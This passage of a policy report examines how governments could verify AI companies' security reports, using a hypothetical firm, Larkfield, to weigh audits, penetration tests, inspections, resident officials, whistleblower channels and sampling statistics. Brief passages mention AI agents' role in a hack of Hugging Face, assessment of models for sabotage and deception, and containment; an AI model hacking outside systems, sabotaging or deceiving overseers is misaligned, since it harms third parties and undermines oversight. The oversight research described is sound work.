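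A trial with six large companies suggests that this could work for security data. *SCRAM* (2020), by De Castro, Lo and colleagues, most of them at MIT, describes how the companies supplied encrypted information about their defences and losses. The researchers calculated how widely the companies had adopted 171 security measures, and linked the losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. No company had to disclose its own answers to the others or to MIT.

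Six companies is close to the number of leading AI developers, and simple totals need little computing power, so the technique is ready for a small pilot. The companies would first have to agree on who counts as able to read the weights, because nobody could check their separate answers for inconsistencies. A company could also enter a false number.

In a group this small, a company could still learn about its rivals by subtracting its own figure from the total, so only the government should see the totals, at least until more companies take part.

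Even a correct total has limited uses. If the number of people across the sector with unfinished background checks rose from two to ten, the government would know that it needed more investigators, but it would still have to ask each company whom to vet.

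## Checking that the reports are true

A security report can be inaccurate even if encryption and locked rooms stop thieves from reading it. Larkfield could send officials a false figure through a perfectly secure portal.

A report can also mislead officials without anyone lying. Larkfield's security team might count 14 people who can read the weights but forget an engineer with an old account on a backup server. Or the count might be right on 30 September and wrong ten days later, when a new project starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing its systems.

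Governments and companies have several ways to check such reports. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Who does it | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A company executive | Someone who answers for a false figure | Honest mistakes, and lies that nobody investigates |
| Internal audit | Staff who report to the board | Evidence from the company's own systems | Problems that the company's leaders want to hide |
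| Outside audit | An independent firm | Judgement from people outside the company | Systems outside the sample, and careful fraud |
| Penetration test | Government hackers | Proof that a defence can fail | Routes that the testers didn't try |
| Inspection | Officials with legal powers | A look at the real machines, records and people | Changes between visits |
| Resident official | Officials based at the company | Observation all year | Anything the company keeps from them |

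### Signed statements

American regulators have tried relying on companies' own accounts of their security, with poor results. The health department at first let health companies assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards, according to Mitch and colleagues. The Defense Department let contractors attest that they followed its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors found contractors that didn't use multifactor login or properly protect sensitive files. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

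A signature is still worth having, because it takes almost no effort and makes one person responsible. Knowingly giving a federal agency a materially false statement is a crime. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. If Larkfield's chief executive had to sign the quarterly return, they would have a strong reason to ask the security team how it counted the 14 people.

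### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the managers whose work they check can't easily silence them. Most listed companies and banks already have an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI company could set one up.

An audit can examine a company's models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. An audit of the surrounding systems would cover most of a security report, including access controls, logs and the protection of weights. It would also be easier to staff than an audit of a model, because ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills it needs. Its findings should stay valid longer too, since access controls change more slowly than the methods people use to get around a model's safeguards.

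Gomez and colleagues favour a team led by a permanent employee who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The employee could examine the most sensitive files, while the specialists would see only what their task required. The company could also make auditors work in a closed environment and end their access when they finished.

Internal auditors are well placed to find an engineer whose access the security team has forgotten, because they could search every server for accounts that can open the weights and compare the result with the team's list. They would find it harder to expose a chief executive who wants to hide a failed test, especially if the founder dominates the board. A government could reduce this problem by asking for the auditors' original findings as well as the company's summary, and letting the head of audit speak to officials without a manager present.

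### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of leading AI companies by independent organisations. They define four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and mostly the company's word about the rest | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Several months or more | Internal records, interviews and repeated tests | Problems in systems they didn't sample |
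| 3 | Several years | Access to every system, with constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The paper recommends the first level of audit for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it considered the third and fourth not yet feasible. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take about 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, so cost is a weak reason to refuse one. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they have an interest in companies adopting them.

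The main advantage of the second level for security reports is that auditors look beyond the product that customers see. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company might protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. An auditor who examined only the public service could then write an accurate report that missed the greatest danger.

Financial auditing shows how independence can fail. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of money if it upset its client. Brundage and colleagues also concede that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from the companies they audit, and they want a separate body to check the auditors' work. A government could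 go further by choosing Larkfield's auditor and charging Larkfield for the audit.

The auditors' tools also need checking. For example, companies that handle payment cards use scanning software to show that they follow the industry's rules. Mitch and colleagues report that researchers found some scanners missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates as a result.

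### Penetration tests and mock attacks

An auditor can confirm that Larkfield has a rule against copying the weights, and a tester can find out whether someone can copy them anyway. Mitch and colleagues describe a proposed federal regime that would use hackers from the NSA or CISA, who already test defence contractors free of charge, and would send their results to the regulator.

The best precedent is in nuclear power. A plant's security plan must explain how the plant would defeat an attack of a defined strength. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks this with a mock attack at least once every three years. Inspectors first work through possible attacks with the plant's staff. A team with simulated weapons then tries to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. If the defence fails, the plant must promptly fix the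 weakness or put temporary protection in place.

Earlier versions of these exercises were much less realistic. In 2003 GAO found that the NRC held them infrequently, that plants added guards or barriers beforehand, and that the attackers had neither realistic weapons nor training in how terrorists operate. Congress began requiring the exercises at least every three years in 2005. The attackers also lacked independence. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the plants, to supply them.

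One lesson for AI companies is that the government should define the attack in advance, as RAND's security levels begin to do, so that a pass means the same thing at each company. Larkfield also shouldn't choose the testers or know the exact week of the test. It could store a worthless file alongside the real weights, with the same size and protection, for the testers to try to steal instead.

If testers steal the file, Larkfield's defences are inadequate. But if they fail, even in a good test, a foreign state with more time and money might still succeed, as Brundage and colleagues note. A test can't establish whether Larkfield has counted its contractors correctly, so officials would also need to inspect records.

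### Inspections

Inspectors of chemical plants dealt with thousands of very different sites. A plant first told the Department of Homeland Security which dangerous chemicals it held. The department then placed high-risk plants in one of four tiers, and each of these plants wrote an assessment of its weaknesses and a security plan. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan, and returned later to check whether the plant was following it.

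The rules set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each plant decide how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues think this flexibility suits varied sites. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one laboratory might do better to secure that building than to fence the whole campus. But the department had to judge each plan, and by the end of 2011, more than four years after the programme began, it had not approved any.

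After Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, CISA said that more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. It also said it would have carried out about 160 inspections a month if the programme had continued.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit an AI company's data centres, interview engineers and executives, watch staff go through a training run or respond to a mock break-in, and compare the security plan with what people actually do. Inspectors could use the quarterly return to decide where to start, much as the NRC uses plants' performance figures to direct its inspections. At Larkfield, they might start with the drop in expert review of training changes.

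The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied mostly use inspections to get problems fixed, and reserve their heaviest penalties for serious or repeated failures. The AI regime they propose would give a company 30 days to repair a critical weakness and 90 days for a moderate one, with monthly meetings to check progress. They couldn't establish which existing regime produced the best security because too little performance data is public, so their case for independent checks is stronger than their case for any particular kind of check.

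### People inside the company

Inspectors who visit once a year can't see what happens between visits, so the NRC also bases at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere on the site without warning, and they move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. At two per company, five AI companies would need only ten such officials. But an AI company's servers may be hundreds of miles from its engineers, so officials based at headquarters would have to visit the data centres too.

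Britain tried a different arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to look for security flaws in the products it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff, but the staff held British security clearances and could examine Huawei's source code. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official, with members from government, the phone companies and Huawei. Outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't controlling the centre's work.

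The board published unflattering findings about Huawei, which was paying for the work. From 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them very old. More fundamentally, the centre struggled to confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Officials blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted the flaws.

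An inspector at Larkfield could face the same difficulty. They might check the access rules on one server and never learn that the weights were on another with looser rules. Hardware attestation would help them check the software on a server, but it would not help them find a second copy of the weights.

The Huawei centre was better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. In 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the faults raised the year before. The British government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027, but the immediate reason was new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply. A similar centre for AI security would need someone with the power to order fixes.

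Foreign-investment agreements put the people who check compliance inside the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can let a foreign investor buy into an American company on conditions. The company may have to appoint a security officer approved by the agencies, add a security director to its board, and pay for an independent monitor who reports to the agencies. The committee oversees more than 200 sets of conditions.

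These agreements still depend partly on what the company chooses to report. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile, which had agreed to conditions when it merged with Sprint. The penalty was for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and for reporting some incidents late. A monitor at Larkfield should therefore be able to read the security logs directly instead of waiting for Larkfield to describe them.

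### What outsiders have checked at AI companies

No single organisation has everything needed to check a security report. Larkfield's staff know its systems but aren't independent. Security firms know how to audit access controls but may never have seen a large training run. The NSA and CAISI each have only part of the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists for different parts of the job, which seems sensible here.

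Outside assessors have so far focused on AI companies' models. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no established practice of assessing the companies' internal processes or attitudes to risk. One of the best early examples they found was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Companies also hold general security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks extended to how AI companies control risk across the whole organisation.

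Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, have since gained access as outside investigators to examine OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides valuable evidence about containment, but the investigators studied the agents' behaviour, not how well OpenAI protects its weights.

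In September, OpenAI published four areas for future assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that a thief could exploit, but a government checking security reports should hear about the flaw immediately.

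On 16 November, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would place assessors inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will assess the alignment of models, safeguards and monitoring systems. They will work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, which will not show how many people can copy the model weights.

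The assessors also appear to have less access than OpenAI first promised. Anthropic had pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The programme shows that a company can give outsiders a secure place to work, which auditors of its security could also use.

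### Employees as a source

Employees sometimes notice what official inspectors miss. In 2007 a former security manager warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant throughout, but it asked the plant's operator to look into the warning, and the operator found no evidence. A guard then filmed his colleagues asleep, and a television station broadcast the video.

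The guard worked for a contractor, Wackenhut. Federal law protects both the operator's own staff and contractors' employees who report nuclear safety concerns. California's SB 53 gives contractors at AI companies no such protection.

Mitch and colleagues propose a confidential channel for AI companies' staff to tell the regulator about false reports or missing safeguards. The regulator could then send inspectors, and the law would forbid companies from punishing staff who used the channel. Brundage and colleagues' highest level of assurance would also include rewards for people who revealed a theft or hidden computing power.

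Three dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from someone who has mishandled secrets. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

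The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also said the researchers feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

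Nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to decide between these accounts. A company has to be able to punish staff who leak secrets, and a government worried about theft would want it to do so. But employees who fear losing their jobs over what they tell an outside investigator will probably withhold information the investigator needs. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not clearly cover a conversation with METR, which is neither.

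Larkfield could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which investigators its staff may speak to, about what, and through which secure system. If a manager thought someone had broken those limits, the investigators could give their account before Larkfield took action. OpenAI's rules for its new assessors cover discussions with employees, though they came too late for the three researchers.

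### Checking 60 accounts at Larkfield

Suppose 2,000 accounts at Larkfield can use its internal models, and a company rule requires a manager to have approved each account within the past 90 days. Inspectors can't check them all in one visit, so they choose 60 at random.

If 5% of the accounts break the rule, each one chosen has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all 60 comply is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the inspectors have about a 95.4% chance of finding at least one violation. That chance would be much lower if violations were rarer.

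| Accounts that break the rule | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | Chance of finding one in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

If all 60 sampled accounts followed the rule, that would be good evidence against widespread carelessness. It wouldn't show that everyone follows the rule, because if close to 100 of the 2,000 accounts broke it, there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. A thief needs only one such account, and if there were only one, the inspectors would have a 3% chance of choosing it. They should therefore check all 14 people who can read the weights, and sample only the rest.

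Advance warning would make the sample less useful. If Larkfield had 100 accounts out of order and fixed 80 of them the week before the inspection, the inspectors' chance of finding one would fall from 95% to 45%. If Larkfield fixed none but poor records kept the inspectors from recognising half of the violations they looked at, their chance would fall from 95% to 78%.

The list that the inspectors choose from might be incomplete, because Larkfield would supply it and might leave out the forgotten engineer's account on the backup server. To check, the inspectors could make their own list from the servers' log-in records and look for accounts that Larkfield hadn't mentioned.

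Even a perfect check of every account would miss a spy whose manager had approved their access. Finding that person would take vetting, monitoring how people use their access, or a report from a colleague.

### Box-ticking and extra insiders

Some security specialists worry that inspections only make companies better at passing inspections. One told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may complete the required steps and assume this makes them secure. Larkfield's managers, for example, could approve every request without reading it. An inspector who only counted signatures would still find Larkfield fully compliant, because all 2,000 accounts would have a signed approval.

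Inspectors can reduce this problem by checking results as well as paperwork. They could ask a manager why a particular person needs access, request an account under an invented name to see whether anyone objects, or have testers try to get the worthless file. Inspectors have to collect some of the same figures each quarter so that officials can compare them, but inspectors should be free to choose the rest of their questions on the day. This takes skill and time, so regulators with thousands of sites often fall back on checklists, but a regulator with five companies has less reason to.

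The other worry is that each additional inspector could steal something or help a thief. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk that outside evaluators can create, including model theft and tampering. Like the officials who read the reports, inspectors could have limited access that expires automatically. Someone checking Larkfield's security rarely needs to open the weights or run the model. They can sit beside an engineer who searches the logs, and leave their notes in the building.

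Inspectors would still learn where the defences are weak, so they would add some risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can read the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping a foreign state. With 14 such people, Larkfield's yearly risk is about 1.4%. Two resident officials with the same access, which they shouldn't have, would raise it to 1.6%. If they recommended removing the three contractors' access and Larkfield did so, the risk would fall to 1.3%, even counting the officials. If Larkfield ignored their advice, the risk would stay at 1.6%, slightly higher than without them.
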